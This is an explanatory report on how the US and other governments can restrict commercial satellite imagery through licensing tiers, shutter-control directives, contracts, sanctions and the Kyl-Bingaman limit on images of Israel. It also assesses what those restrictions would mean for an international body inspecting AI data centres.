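# Government control over commercial satellite imagery, and what it means for an international inspectorate of AI facilities

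## What does an inspectorate buy when it buys satellite images, and where can a state step in?

Commercial satellite images are pictures of the Earth's surface that companies take from orbit and license to customers. Farmers, insurers, newspapers, aid agencies and armies all buy them, and they can get images of almost any place on Earth. *The future of Earth observation*, by the journalist David (2026), describes observing the Earth from orbit as increasingly private, but every company still needs a state's permission to run its satellites. States have used this power, along with their money and influence, to limit what other customers can get, as they did with images of the Middle East in 2026.

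Such limits would matter a good deal to an inspectorate, meaning an international body that checks whether states keep an agreement. No inspectorate for AI exists. If states agreed, for example, to cap the size of data centres and set up a body to check, that body could ask governments with spy satellites for pictures of a site, or it could buy them. A government passes on the images that suit it. It may hold back those that show its own or its allies' facilities, or that would reveal how good its satellites are, and the inspectorate has no way of knowing what is missing. The accused state can dismiss the evidence as the work of a rival's intelligence service, and the government asked for help learns which site is under suspicion. An inspectorate that buys images chooses the place and date itself and can check one company's picture against another's. Pictures from above would show a data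 centre's buildings, cooling plant and power supply, but not what its chips compute.

### How the market works

The operator is the company that decides what a satellite photographs, and it holds the licence. eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the online text of the US federal rules, defines the operator by who has the final say over what the instrument collects. Another firm may own the spacecraft or the ground station without becoming the operator. In *U.S. Commercial Space Regulation* (2023), Goehring counted 44 companies with US remote sensing licences, about half of which had a satellite in orbit.

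Many buyers deal with a reseller instead. SpyMeSat's *Archive Imagery* page, for instance, offers pictures from the American operators Vantor and Planet, the South Korean KOMPSAT satellites and the Singaporean TeLEOS satellites. Operators also sell each other's images. Planet's *Licensing Information* includes separate terms for SPOT and Pléiades, two satellite families owned by the European company Airbus. Using a reseller is easier for the buyer, but a government can still step in because the picture comes from a licensed satellite. When a partner firm sells Planet images, the order also identifies the final customer to Planet and includes Planet's own licence.

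A customer who needs a new picture of a site orders tasking, which means the operator points a satellite at the site and photographs it. Customers can also buy pictures already taken from an archive, and SkyWatch's *The ultimate satellite imagery guide* recommends starting there because it is faster and cheaper. The archive may also show an inspectorate what a site looked like before anyone suspected it, but that depends largely on what earlier customers ordered. Planet is a partial exception because its stated goal is to image the whole world every day, although the small satellites that do this give much less detail than the ones customers task.

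Most of these pictures are optical. An optical satellite records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, but its images take training to read. In principle, anyone can now task the operator Umbra's radar satellites through an app named SkyFi, though Geoawesome, a site about mapping technology, adds that this assumes the customer already understands radar, tasking and the app.

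Revisit time, the interval between one chance to photograph a place and the next, limits how often a buyer can look. A single satellite in low orbit may offer a good view of a site every few days, while a fleet can offer several a day. An inspectorate could follow the construction of a large building with images taken weeks apart, but to have a chance of catching lorries removing equipment, it would need images taken hours apart.

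With the picture comes a usage licence, and this is what the customer actually pays for. Under Maxar's *Product Terms and Conditions* (2021) (Maxar now trades as Vantor), images are "licensed and not sold". Maxar (2021) also requires a separate licence before a customer passes copies to anyone else. BlackSky's *Imagery products & analytic products rights* sets out four levels for customers outside government, among them non-governmental and global development organisations:

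- use inside one organisation
- sharing within a group of two to five
- sharing within a larger group
- public release, for which BlackSky must approve the use beforehand

An inspectorate reports to its member states, so the cheapest licence level would probably be useless to it. It would also have to check how long its rights to the images last, because it may need to produce them as evidence years later. BlackSky's licence is perpetual, but Planet's *Master Content License Agreement* (2023), since replaced by a 2026 version, required the customer to destroy all copies when the agreement ended.

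### Ground sample distance

Laws and contracts usually describe an image's level of detail by its ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller GSD means finer detail.

Take an object 10 m long and 2 m wide, roughly the footprint of a lorry. At a GSD of 2 m it is five pixels long and one pixel wide, which makes 5 pixels. At 0.4 m it is 25 pixels long and five wide, which makes 125. For an object of length $L$ and width $W$ at a GSD of $g$, the number of pixels is

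$$N = \frac{L \times W}{g^2}$$

so the two cases are 20/4 = 5 and 20/0.16 = 125. The GSD enters as a square, which is why a fivefold improvement gives 25 times as many pixels. BlackSky's newest satellites reach 35 cm, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *New Eight-Figure International Contract Goes to BlackSky*, and at that GSD the same object fills about 163.

Five pixels in a row make a short smear that could be a lorry, a shipping container or a piece of wall. With 125, an analyst can see an outline and make a reasonable guess. (Real images do a little worse than the formula, because objects rarely line up with the pixel grid and each pixel covers more ground when the satellite looks at a slant.) A rule that kept images finer than 2 m off the market would therefore remove small objects from the picture but leave large ones, since a hall 200 m by 100 m would still fill 5,000 pixels.

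### Why states license private satellites

States license these satellites because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether an agency or a company carries them out. Company activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*). Goehring, a lawyer at the US Department of Defense, explains that if a company broke an international obligation in space, the law would treat the breach as the state's own, and the state could owe compensation. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite also keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit.

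Article VI leaves the method to each state. The United States chose licences, and Congress wrote the licensing system for imaging satellites into law in 1992. France has had a law on space operations since 2008.

Governments get their power over satellite images from national laws, which states have written separately and for their own security. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not mention images, and a state could satisfy it with a licence that dealt only with running the satellite safely and lawfully. The Space Review notes that neither the treaty nor the UN's 1986 principles on remote sensing explicitly regulates private operators, and that no international licensing framework exists. A buyer therefore deals with several national regulators. None of them can close the whole market, but the buyer has no common rule to appeal to when one of them closes its part.

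An inspectorate would still fall under Article VI if it launched its own satellites. When an international organisation acts in space, it shares the responsibility with those members that have joined the treaty.

### One order, from request to delivery

Suppose an inspectorate hears of unexplained construction at a remote site and wants a new optical image within the week. A government may have intervened before the inspectorate places its order, through the satellite operator's licence. If the licence forbids the sale of images finer than a certain GSD, or of a certain place, the operator will not offer them.

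The next step is the purchase contract. Under Airbus' *Terms and Conditions*, as they stood in November 2024, the customer marks an area, picks a sensor and, for a new image, chooses the timing and level of service. Airbus may refuse the request if it does not consider the collection "reasonably practicable or permitted", and may propose a different collection. The order binds the customer once Airbus sends its acceptance. At Maxar, an order goes through regulatory review after the customer has agreed to it, and Maxar can cancel it by email, without penalty, if it concludes that the law forbids the sale.

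Maxar also reserves the right to reject an order for any reason. Sellers in many trades do the same, but here the clause gives governments an informal way to restrict sales. An official can ask the company not to sell images of an area, and the company can agree, without either needing to cite a law. Under terms like these, a customer whose order is refused because of such voluntary withholding has no obvious claim.

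A government can also intervene at the contract stage as a customer, by buying all the images of an area, or all of a satellite's capacity, so that nobody else can. This requires a specially negotiated exclusive contract. The standard terms of Airbus and Planet are non-exclusive.

Sanctions on either the buyer or the seller can stop an order. Under Airbus terms, if one party is put on a sanctions list, the other can suspend or end the contract at once. Sanctions seem more likely to fall on an inspectorate's member states than on the inspectorate itself. Planet's 2023 agreement barred customers from providing images, directly or indirectly, to places under US sanctions, with examples including Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria. On a plain reading, an inspectorate with Iran as a member would have needed US authorisation to show Iran a Planet image. Maxar's terms go further and bar customers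 from knowingly doing business with groups likely to use the images for purposes "adverse to the interests of the United States Government or Maxar generally". It is hard to say how a court would apply that to a body whose findings might embarrass the United States.

If the order gets through these steps, the operator sends commands to the satellite, which photographs the site and transmits the data to a ground station. At this stage a government can use shutter control, the power to make a licensed operator stop or limit collecting or distributing images. The Airbus terms state that French authorities may prohibit or limit the collection of high-performance images, temporarily or permanently. US licences give the government a comparable power over some classes of satellite. Planet told its customers in 2023 that it might have to stop collecting or distributing images "in certain areas for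 certain periods of time", and that this would not count as a breach.

The last step is release. The operator processes the data, adds the picture to its archive and sends the customer a copy. For Pléiades Neo images, Airbus allows twelve working hours for this, or six hours at any time of day for a rush order. A government that has let the satellite take the picture can still forbid its distribution, and the same ban can cover older pictures of the site. This usually harms an inspectorate less than a ban on taking the picture, because an archived image may be released when the ban ends, while a missed one can't be taken later. Under the Airbus terms, French control continues after delivery and extends to customers who pass images on to others.

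| Point of intervention | Which state can act | What the buyer experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's licence | The state that licenses the operator | Some places, or some levels of detail, never go on sale |
| Purchase contract | Any state with influence over the operator, or enough money | A refusal, or another customer with first claim |
| Sanctions on seller or buyer | The operator's state, the buyer's host state, or a state whose banks handle the payment | No contract, or a ban on showing the image to some members |
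| Collection | The licensing state, and in practice a state that hosts the ground station | A permanent gap in the record |
| Release from the archive | The licensing state | A late image, or none |

The buyer may not be able to tell which of these has happened, if any. Maxar's delivery dates are estimates, and the company accepts no liability for missing them. An operator has to notify the customer if it blames a government order under the force majeure clause, which excuses failures outside its control, but it does not have to explain why it failed to get an image in time. Without an explanation, the inspectorate could not tell government interference from cloud or a busy satellite.

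The sensed state, whose territory appears in the image, can complain to the operator or press the licensing government, but having the site on its soil doesn't give it control over any step in the table. That would give an AI inspectorate little protection. The United States and China have many of the largest data centres and also license many of the satellites, so the government under inspection would often be the one that could restrict the imagery.

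## What does a US licence allow the government to order?

The US government gets its main legal power over commercial satellite images from the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, which requires private operators to hold a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. The detailed rules are in Part 960 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Department of Commerce rewrote in 2020. The online edition of the Code (eCFR) still carried the 2020 text in August 2026. Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs (CRSRA), a division of the Office of Space Commerce within the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issues the licences. It had four staff in 2023, according to Payload's *The future of CRSRA with its new director*.

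### Who needs a licence

Anyone who operates an imaging satellite from inside the United States needs a licence, whatever their nationality. "US persons", a term that covers citizens, lawful permanent residents and companies organised under US law, need one wherever they operate from. A company can't avoid the requirement by working through a subsidiary or affiliate. It can end its licence by transferring its satellites to a foreign operator abroad, but only if the Secretary of Commerce approves.

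Firms that only carry out an operator's instructions need no licence of their own. But Commerce explains in its 2020 commentary on the rule that the operator must make sure, usually by contract, that these firms follow the conditions of the operator's licence, and that it may not use a firm that won't. An order to an American operator would therefore also bind the ground stations it rents, including those in other countries.

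Buyers need no licence either. According to Commerce's commentary, an operator can sign a contract to sell images to a foreign company or government through a cloud service without telling Commerce. But if the customer wants the satellite to send data straight to its own ground station, Commerce has to approve a change to the licence unless the licence already lists that station. An inspectorate could therefore download images of a site without US approval of the sale, but it would need US consent to install its own receiving antenna.

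### The test for each tier

Commerce sorts every satellite system into one of three tiers according to who else sells comparable data. The test is foreign availability, meaning whether a customer can already get such images from someone without a US licence. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023) gives the number of licences in each tier in mid-2023.

| | Who else offers comparable data | Must the operator obey limited-operations directives? | Can the government add temporary conditions? | Licences, mid-2023 |
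|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Someone outside US licensing, usually a foreign operator | No | No | 74 |
| Tier 2 | Only other US licensees | Yes | No | 1 |
| Tier 3 | Nobody | Yes | Yes | 22 |

The test is in section 960.6, and its outcome depends on four terms. Commerce looks at a system's *capability*, so a company whose camera can achieve 1 m resolution cannot get an easier licence by promising to sell only 5 m images. It compares *unenhanced data*, meaning the instrument's raw or lightly corrected output, including basic images but not analysis that someone adds later.

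The other source must also be *available*, meaning that non-government customers can get the data readily and consistently. Free images from the European Sentinel satellites qualify even though a public programme supplies them. India's Cartosat-3 satellite takes 0.25 m images, but earlier editions of NOAA's document excluded it as a benchmark because access was "very constrained". A foreign satellite whose images customers can't buy therefore doesn't exempt an American one from shutter control.

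Finally, the data must be *substantially the same*, which Commerce takes to mean that a customer would accept one source as a substitute for the other. It considers GSD, revisit time, the number of colour bands, the time of day the satellite passes, and any limits that a foreign government puts on its own operators. In 2023 NOAA's benchmark for black-and-white optical images was 0.30 m, which customers could get from the French Pléiades Neo and Chinese Jilin-1 satellites. On GSD alone, a system like BlackSky's, at 0.35 m, would look like Tier 1, but an unusually short revisit time, which an inspectorate would value, might still put it in a higher tier.

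For radar, NOAA uses a measure called information density, in bits per square metre, which rises with finer detail and a cleaner signal. It treats two systems as comparable if their densities are within 25 per cent of each other. The Finnish operator ICEYE led the market in 2023 with a density of 115, so an American radar satellite with about 140 would probably have counted as comparable, and one with 200 would not.

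### Why Commerce chose foreign availability

Commerce originally proposed instead, in a 2019 draft, to sort systems by the risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial satellite would land in the high-risk group, and Commerce accepted much of this. In its commentary, it argued that restricting an American company protects little if a foreign one sells the same picture, and that strict rules had arguably driven some businesses abroad. In 2006 there were 25 US licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 Commerce estimated that more than 250 further foreign systems had started work or were planned.

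The argument depends on the foreign company still selling in a crisis. If France, say, restricted its operators at the same time, American Tier 1 operators might be the only source left, and Washington could not use a directive to stop them. Commerce considers foreign restrictions when it compares systems, but it makes the comparison in advance and can't later move a system up a tier because the foreign source is no longer available. A system moves up only when its operator asks for a change to its licence, for example to add a better instrument, and Commerce must then warn the operator of the new conditions and let it withdraw the request.

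The one-way rule helps an inspectorate because it leaves a growing number of American operators outside formal shutter control. But where the test prevents the government from ordering an American operator to stop, the inspectorate could probably buy from a foreign supplier anyway. The government keeps its power over the images that no foreign company offers, which are the hardest for a buyer to replace.

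Commerce decides the tier, but the departments of Defense and State can ask it to reconsider and can appeal if it refuses. Commerce's commentary allows them to raise security and foreign-policy concerns unrelated to availability, so a system that passes the market test could, in principle, still end up in a higher tier.

American officials also had a reason to want more operators in Tier 2, since the government keeps its authority over the best satellites if they are American. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024) lists "maximize the number of 'Tier 2' licenses" as one of several informal measures of success that people named when discussing the new rule in 2020, but three years later there was one Tier 2 licence.

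In mid-2023, 23 of 97 licences, or about 24 per cent, were in Tiers 2 and 3. That percentage is a poor guide to the share of useful images that the government could block, because universities hold some of the licences and a single licence can cover a large fleet. Systems are also placed in Tier 3 precisely because nobody else offers what they can collect.

### What Tier 1 operators still have to do

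All licences contain the nine conditions in section 960.8. Most are administrative, such as reporting launches and malfunctions and letting Commerce inspect the system at 48 hours' notice. One limits the detail of images of Israel, and another requires operators to make images of a country's territory available to its government on request.

A further condition requires operators to run their systems in a way that preserves US national security, but only "as articulated in the other conditions included in this license". A Tier 1 licence has no condition about directives, so this requirement does not bring back shutter control for Tier 1 operators. Section 960.11 also prevents the government from adding conditions to an existing licence, except through a change the operator requests or through enforcement. If a Tier 1 operator refused to stop photographing a region, Commerce would have no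 breach of the licence to punish.

The government can still ask an operator in any tier to withhold images. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had pressured satellite companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones.

Operators in Tiers 2 and 3 must be ready for a directive at all times. They need encryption with keys of at least 256 bits that they can switch on immediately for commands to the satellite and for any data the directive names. The Office of Space Commerce's *CRSRA Application Guide* (2026) asks applicants for at least two people, or one person and a staffed response team, who can control the satellites and whom officials can always reach. Commerce may test this readiness during an inspection, and an operator that fails is in breach even if no directive is in force. While a directive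 applies, Commerce can enter any part of the system without notice. For breaches, it can impose civil penalties, seize objects with a warrant, and ask a federal court to suspend or end the licence.

### Temporary conditions on Tier 3 systems

Tier 3 licences can also carry restrictions that apply every day, not only in a crisis. When Commerce places a system in Tier 3, it notifies the departments of Defense and State, which have 21 days to propose conditions. Commerce is supposed to write the least restrictive conditions possible. It asks, among other things, whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work, and whether the government could protect itself another way. But Commerce must accept the answers that Defense or State gives, which weakens this test. If it disagrees, its main recourse is to take the dispute to a higher level of government.

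A condition initially lasts at most one year. The year starts when the government first gets data good enough to judge what the system can do, so a launch delay doesn't use up any of it. Commerce can extend the condition twice, by up to a year each time. If a satellite delivers its first test images on 1 March 2027, a condition on it would end by 1 March 2028, or by 1 March 2030 after two extensions. It can continue past that date only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State requests it, and neither can delegate the request.

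Commerce designed these conditions to give the armed forces time to adapt to a new kind of image, for instance by changing what they leave in the open. Foreign companies will probably offer the same kind of image before long, and the armed forces should have adapted by then.

While a condition keeps some kind of data off the market, those data do not count as "available", so a second American company with the same capability also goes into Tier 3. When the condition expires and both companies can sell the data, Commerce moves both to Tier 2. The special conditions no longer apply, but both companies must still obey shutter-control directives until a seller outside US licensing offers comparable data.

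The first group of temporary conditions expired on 19 July 2023, three years after the new rule began. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* reported that NOAA removed 39 of them. These included all the temporary conditions then in force on X-band radar, a common type of imaging radar, and some of the limits on rapid revisits and on photographing other satellites. Before the 2020 rule, American radar companies could not take images finer than 0.5 m, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 m. Payload reported that Umbra, an American radar operator, took a more detailed image after the restrictions ended, so the public knows of at least one company the restrictions had affected.

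NOAA kept a small number of conditions at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must renew them each year. It also loosened the limits on certain imaging modes, so operators could use those modes over all but "less than 1%" of the Earth's surface. One per cent is about 5 million square kilometres, so the excluded area could in theory be larger than India, and NOAA's announcement does not identify it. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that officials write these conditions separately for each company, and that CRSRA did not provide a detailed list of those it had lifted. An inspectorate whose site fell inside the excluded area would probably find out only when an operator declined its order.

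### A limited-operations directive, step by step

An April 2017 agreement between the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and the Interior and the Director of National Intelligence sets the procedure for a directive. Commerce reprinted the agreement as Appendix D to Part 960, and the regulations use that version even if the parties later change the agreement. Section IV(D) covers the "interruption of normal commercial operations".

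Before the US government can order a licensed company to limit its satellite imagery, the case must fit one of two grounds. The Secretary of Defense can act during a period of increased concern for national security, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For example, military planners might want to stop sales of new images of a region that American forces are about to enter, where an inspectorate is watching a data centre. The Secretary of State can act where a limit is necessary to meet international obligations or foreign policy interests. The foreign policy ground is broad enough to cover an ally's request to keep a facility out of view.

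Officials from the departments then try to agree on the limits. They must leave enough time for the Secretary of Commerce to speak personally to the other secretary before the decision. Defense or State can skip this if its secretary decides the matter is too urgent.

Only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State, or someone acting in either post, can then make the decision. This restriction probably does more than any other part of the procedure to keep directives rare, because an official who merely finds an image inconvenient has to persuade a member of the cabinet.

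The agreement asks for conditions covering "the smallest area" and "the shortest period necessary". The secretary must also consider milder measures than a ban, such as delaying the images, reducing their quality, narrowing the satellite's field of view, obscuring part of a picture, or encrypting the data. Some of these would still leave an inspectorate with useful images. If the government reduced the resolution from a GSD of 0.3 m to 1 m, the lorry from the earlier example would shrink from about 222 pixels to 20, but a large hall would still be easy to see. If the operator had to obscure the site itself, the inspectorate would get nothing useful.

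The preference for small areas and short periods is only guidance. The agreement sets no maximum area or duration for the limits and no deadline for reviewing them, whereas the temporary conditions on Tier 3 systems have an expiry date. Part 960 describes the limits as temporary but does not specify how long they can last.

After deciding, the secretary sends Commerce a written determination describing the interest at risk. Commerce must notify the operators immediately, and the limits then apply. The President's advisers on national security and on science also receive copies of the determination. The operators need not receive one, and Commerce can't share another department's information without that department's approval unless the law requires disclosure. An operator may therefore have to stop doing something without being told why. Part 960 doesn't require the government to publish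 a directive or the operator to tell its customers about it, so an inspectorate could not treat public silence as proof that no directive was in force.

The Secretary of Commerce can object to the limits but must impose them at the same time. The President's national security adviser may then bring the secretaries together to seek agreement and, if that fails, refer the dispute to the President. The departments are to make every effort to settle it within seven working days. A dispute that reached the adviser on a Monday would ideally end by Wednesday of the following week, nine days later. A fleet that normally had three chances a day to photograph the site would have missed 27 by then, even if Commerce won.

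The rule has no exception for images already in an operator's archive, but a directive applies only to licensees. It would not cover copies that an inspectorate had already downloaded, unless the purchase contract gave the operator some right to recall them. An inspectorate therefore has good reason to collect images of important sites early and store them.

### Can anyone challenge a directive?

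Operators can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce against some licensing decisions, including decisions to refuse a licence, assign it to a particular tier or impose a condition. They must appeal within 21 days and show that the decision was arbitrary, unlawful or based on a clear factual error. A hearing officer makes a recommendation to the Secretary, who decides the appeal. The operator can then go to federal court.

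The list of decisions open to appeal does not mention directives. An operator could argue that a directive imposes a condition, since the 2017 agreement refers to "limiting conditions". Commerce could reply that the relevant condition is the duty to obey directives, which the operator accepted with its licence.

Even if the operator won that point, section 960.18(c) excludes any part of an appeal that involves military or foreign affairs functions. The exclusion follows the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. According to Commerce's commentary, an operator appealing a temporary Tier 3 condition could challenge whether officials followed the correct procedure, but not the military reason for the condition. Since every directive rests on national security, international obligations or foreign policy, the same approach would leave an operator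 very little to challenge.

The operator might still object that the wrong official made the decision behind the directive. It could not rely on the agreement between the departments alone, because the agreement states that it creates no legal rights. But section 960.9, which contains the duty to obey directives, limits that duty to directives that follow a decision by the Secretary of Defense or of State under the agreed procedure. A directive based on a more junior official's decision would arguably fall outside the duty. An objection that the area was larger than necessary would be much harder to win, because the area needed depends on the military reason.

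An inspectorate that failed to get an image would have even fewer options, because it would be a customer, and the decisions on the list all concern applicants and licensees.

The constitutional objection is more serious and unresolved. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, or orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. A directive that forbids an operator to release a picture it has already taken looks much like prior restraint, and no judge has to approve it first.

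In reply, the government could cite *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the basis for much of the law of prior restraint. The Supreme Court accepted in that case that a government at war might stop someone publishing the sailing dates of troop ships or the location of troops, both of which satellite images can show. The government could also argue that the operator agreed to the condition when it took the licence, although courts do not always let the state require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a permit. A ban on taking pictures would probably be easier to defend than a ban on releasing them, because the Constitution protects gathering information less clearly than publishing it.

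The tiers in the 2020 rule may have strengthened the government's position in court. Judges tend to ask whether a restraint would achieve anything, and it is hard to justify suppressing an image that anyone can buy from a foreign seller. Under the rule, directives apply only to systems that offered something foreign sellers did not when Commerce last assessed them, so the government can argue that its order would keep the information from an enemy. That argument is weaker if the directive lasts for months or is meant to spare a government embarrassment.

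No court appears to have ruled on shutter control, so the outcome of a challenge is uncertain. An inspectorate based abroad would be poorly placed to bring one, because the Supreme Court held in 2020, in a dispute over conditions on aid funding, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An operator or an American newspaper would have to sue instead, and the directive might well end before the court ruled.

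### How the power has changed since 1994

Shutter control is older than the 2020 rule. President Clinton's directive of March 1994, which opened the way for American companies to sell detailed images from space, already allowed the government to limit collection and distribution when national security or foreign policy was at risk. The Secretary of Commerce made that decision in consultation with Defense or State, and a secretary who disagreed could appeal to the President. The 2017 agreement gives the decision to Defense or State and leaves Commerce to carry it out, so the department with the most interest in keeping the companies in business has lost some influence.

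Fewer operators are now exposed to this power. Under the 2006 version of Part 960, all licensees had to accept shutter control, and their licences could also contain permanent limits on resolution, night-time images and where satellites sent their data. Officials from several departments agreed on these conditions without public comment, and could add more after issuing the licence. Applicants had no right to see the conditions in advance. The 2020 rule ended the practice of adding conditions later, removed most of the permanent ones and exempted Tier 1 from directives.

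An inspectorate buying images from American operators in 2010 would have faced the same formal risk with each of them. The risk now depends on the operator's tier, so an inspectorate has reason to check its supplier's tier.

### Are operators' tiers public?

The government does not appear to publish operators' tiers. The Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization* explains the test and says the office will update the technical thresholds at least quarterly, but it names no operator's tier. NOAA's 2023 document gives the totals and the foreign satellites it uses for comparison. When a system moves to a lower tier, Commerce must tell the operator in writing but need not tell anyone else. A completed licence application form is controlled information, although the applicant may share it.

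Planet and Vantor are the American operators that an inspectorate would be most likely to use for optical images, but these official documents don't list either company's tier. Planet's 2023 warning to customers about possible interruptions would fit a Tier 2 or 3 licence for at least some of its satellites, but a cautious lawyer might also have included it to cover every possibility. The published thresholds allow a rough guess at a tier from a satellite's GSD, but Commerce weighs many other factors, and a company can hold several licences in different tiers.

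Knowing the tier also wouldn't tell an inspectorate whether an operator must obey directives, because applicants can ask Commerce to waive or adjust any of the standard conditions, including that duty, if there is good cause and the law allows it. An inspectorate would do better to ask each operator, before signing a contract, whether the licence for the satellites to be used contains the duty. An operator can answer without revealing anything about a particular directive, and if it refuses, the inspectorate should probably assume that the duty applies.

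### Is the government about to change the rule?

There are signs of interest in changing Part 960, but no formal proposal seems to be pending. CRSRA collected complaints and suggestions in July 2024, in the Office of Space Commerce's *Listening Session on Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*. Its briefing that October listed problems with the current rule. For example, it is increasingly hard to say who operates a satellite when one company owns the camera and another flies the spacecraft. The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* (2026), a March 2026 proposal for authorising new kinds of space activity, leaves out imaging satellites on the ground that existing law clearly covers them. The mid-2026 application form still refers to Part 960.

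A more modest change is before Congress. H.R. 1325, a House bill, went to the Senate's commerce committee in March 2025, and SatNews (2026) still treated it as pending in July 2026. The Senate text, the *Commercial Remote Sensing Amendment Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would amend the annual reports on licensing. According to SatNews, the bill would make NOAA report publicly on its reasons for placing systems in their tiers, but would leave the national security criteria unchanged. If NOAA gave enough detail, a buyer might then be able to work out which operators have to obey directives.

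## Why are images of Israel limited by law, and how was the limit relaxed?

The licence condition on images of Israel, which applies to American operators in all three tiers, comes from the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, section 1064 of the defence authorisation act for 1997. For more than two decades, it kept American companies from selling images of Israel with a GSD finer than 2 m. The amendment is still in force, but the Department of Commerce relaxed the limit to 0.4 m in July 2020. A lorry that covers 5 pixels at 2 m covers 125 at 0.4 m. No other country seems to have such protection. In NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country*, the imagery analyst Matt Korda pointed out that the restriction doesn't even cover the United States.

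### How the limit works

Under Section 1064, a federal agency may license a company to collect or distribute satellite images of Israel only if the images are "no more detailed or precise than satellite imagery of Israel" that commercial sources already offer. An agency must apply the same test before it declassifies or otherwise releases the government's own satellite images.

Congress left it to the Commerce Department to set the resolution limit. The department must find out how detailed an image of Israel customers can buy from sellers outside the United States, then publish a figure in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under section 960.8(i) of the licensing rules in the eCFR, no licensee may distribute images of Israel finer than the latest published figure. The condition also covers processed data and products made from the images. Brothers (2020), presenting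 the regulator's review of the limit in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, explained that the condition treats radar and optical satellites alike.

The limit stays in force until Commerce publishes a new figure or Congress repeals the amendment, unlike the conditions on Tier 3 systems, which are temporary.

Operators may still take sharper images, because the licence condition only forbids distributing them. In practice, they keep the original and sell a version degraded to the permitted GSD. If the limit is relaxed, they can sell the original.

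The limit has also affected images of places outside Israel. The amendment names only Israel, but US regulators applied it to Gaza and the West Bank too. In *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (2018), the Oxford archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley attributed this to the fact that no US government had recognised a Palestinian state. Operators also apply the limit more widely than they have to. Joe Morrison of the radar company Umbra said in Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* that there was "absolutely no upside to testing the limits of this thing", and that Umbra applies the limit to the whole of any picture of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt if one corner includes Israel.

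### Why Congress passed it

Israel had worried for several years about who would get detailed pictures of its territory. In 1992 the United Arab Emirates applied to buy an imaging satellite from an American firm, and the State Department refused, reportedly in part because of Israeli pressure. In 1994 the American company Eyeglass announced a ground station in Riyadh that would have given the Saudi authorities detailed images of the whole Middle East. Israel lobbied against it for months, and members of Congress including Bingaman and Kyl wrote to the Secretary of Commerce. In May 1995 Eyeglass promised that its satellites would not cover Israel.

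Kyl presented the amendment as a response to President Clinton's declassification of more than 860,000 spy satellite pictures from 1960 to 1972. On 25 June 1996 the Israeli newspaper *Yediot Aharonot* printed one of them, a 1971 picture of the nuclear reactor at Dimona, on its front page. Kyl introduced his amendment in the Senate the next day. Zerbini and Fradley recount his argument that Clinton's order "could unintentionally have a deleterious impact" on Israel's security. Israel has never opened Dimona to international inspectors, so the picture showed the sort of site that an inspectorate would want to watch.

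The Senate approved the amendment by voice vote, and Aviation Week's *Senate provision stops sale of high resolution imagery of Israel* described that version as a ban on selling "spy-quality" images. Negotiators from the two houses then softened it, according to Aviation Week's *Conferees water down provision on sale of spy-quality imagery*. The final text lets American companies match their foreign competitors.

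### Why the limit stayed at 2 m

Regulators first settled on a limit of 1 m, because Russia was already selling 2 m images taken on film. US officials judged in November 1996 that these were as good as 1 m digital images. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments decided that 1 m images of Israel were not reliably on sale after all, and barred American companies from offering them. From then until 2020 the limit was 2 m.

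New licensing rules in 2006 committed Commerce to reviewing the foreign market at least once a year and publishing what it found. Zerbini and Fradley could find no published findings, only a brief mention of a 2007 review that changed nothing. Meanwhile, foreign companies had begun to sell much finer images. The archaeologists checked what each had in its archive:

| Satellites | Launched | GSD as sold | Archive coverage in about 2017 |
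|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades (France) | 2011 and 2012 | 0.5 m | All of Israel and Palestine |
| Kompsat-3 (South Korea) | 2012 | 0.5 m | All of Israel and Palestine |
| Deimos-2 (Spain) | 2014 | 0.75 m | 26% of Israel, 44% of the West Bank |
| TripleSat (Britain and China) | 2015 | 0.8 m | Nearly all of Israel and Palestine |
| Kompsat-3A (South Korea) | 2015 | 0.4 m | 6% of Israel, 16% of Palestine |

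(The sellers improve these figures a little by recalculating each picture on a finer grid. The Pléiades cameras collect at 0.7 m, for example.)

On this evidence the limit should have been relaxed in about 2012. But it follows the foreign market only if an official makes a finding, and for years nobody with influence asked for one about Israel. The regulator had few staff and little money, and any decision about Israel was politically awkward. American operators stood to gain only modestly from a change and risked annoying the administration by asking for one. Regulators did relax the general limit for the rest of the world, from 0.5 m to 0.25 m, after the American operator DigitalGlobe pressed them about foreign competition.

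Many sellers also believed that the law was stricter than it was. American resellers need no licence, so they can sell foreign images of Israel at any resolution. But when Zerbini and Fradley tried to buy some in early 2017, one American reseller at first refused. Another insisted that it could not supply Pléiades images finer than 2 m, yet offered them Kompsat-3A images, which are sharper. Google Earth blurred most of its Airbus images of Israel, except for a few strips along the borders. Sellers could likewise refuse to supply an inspectorate with images that they are legally free to sell.

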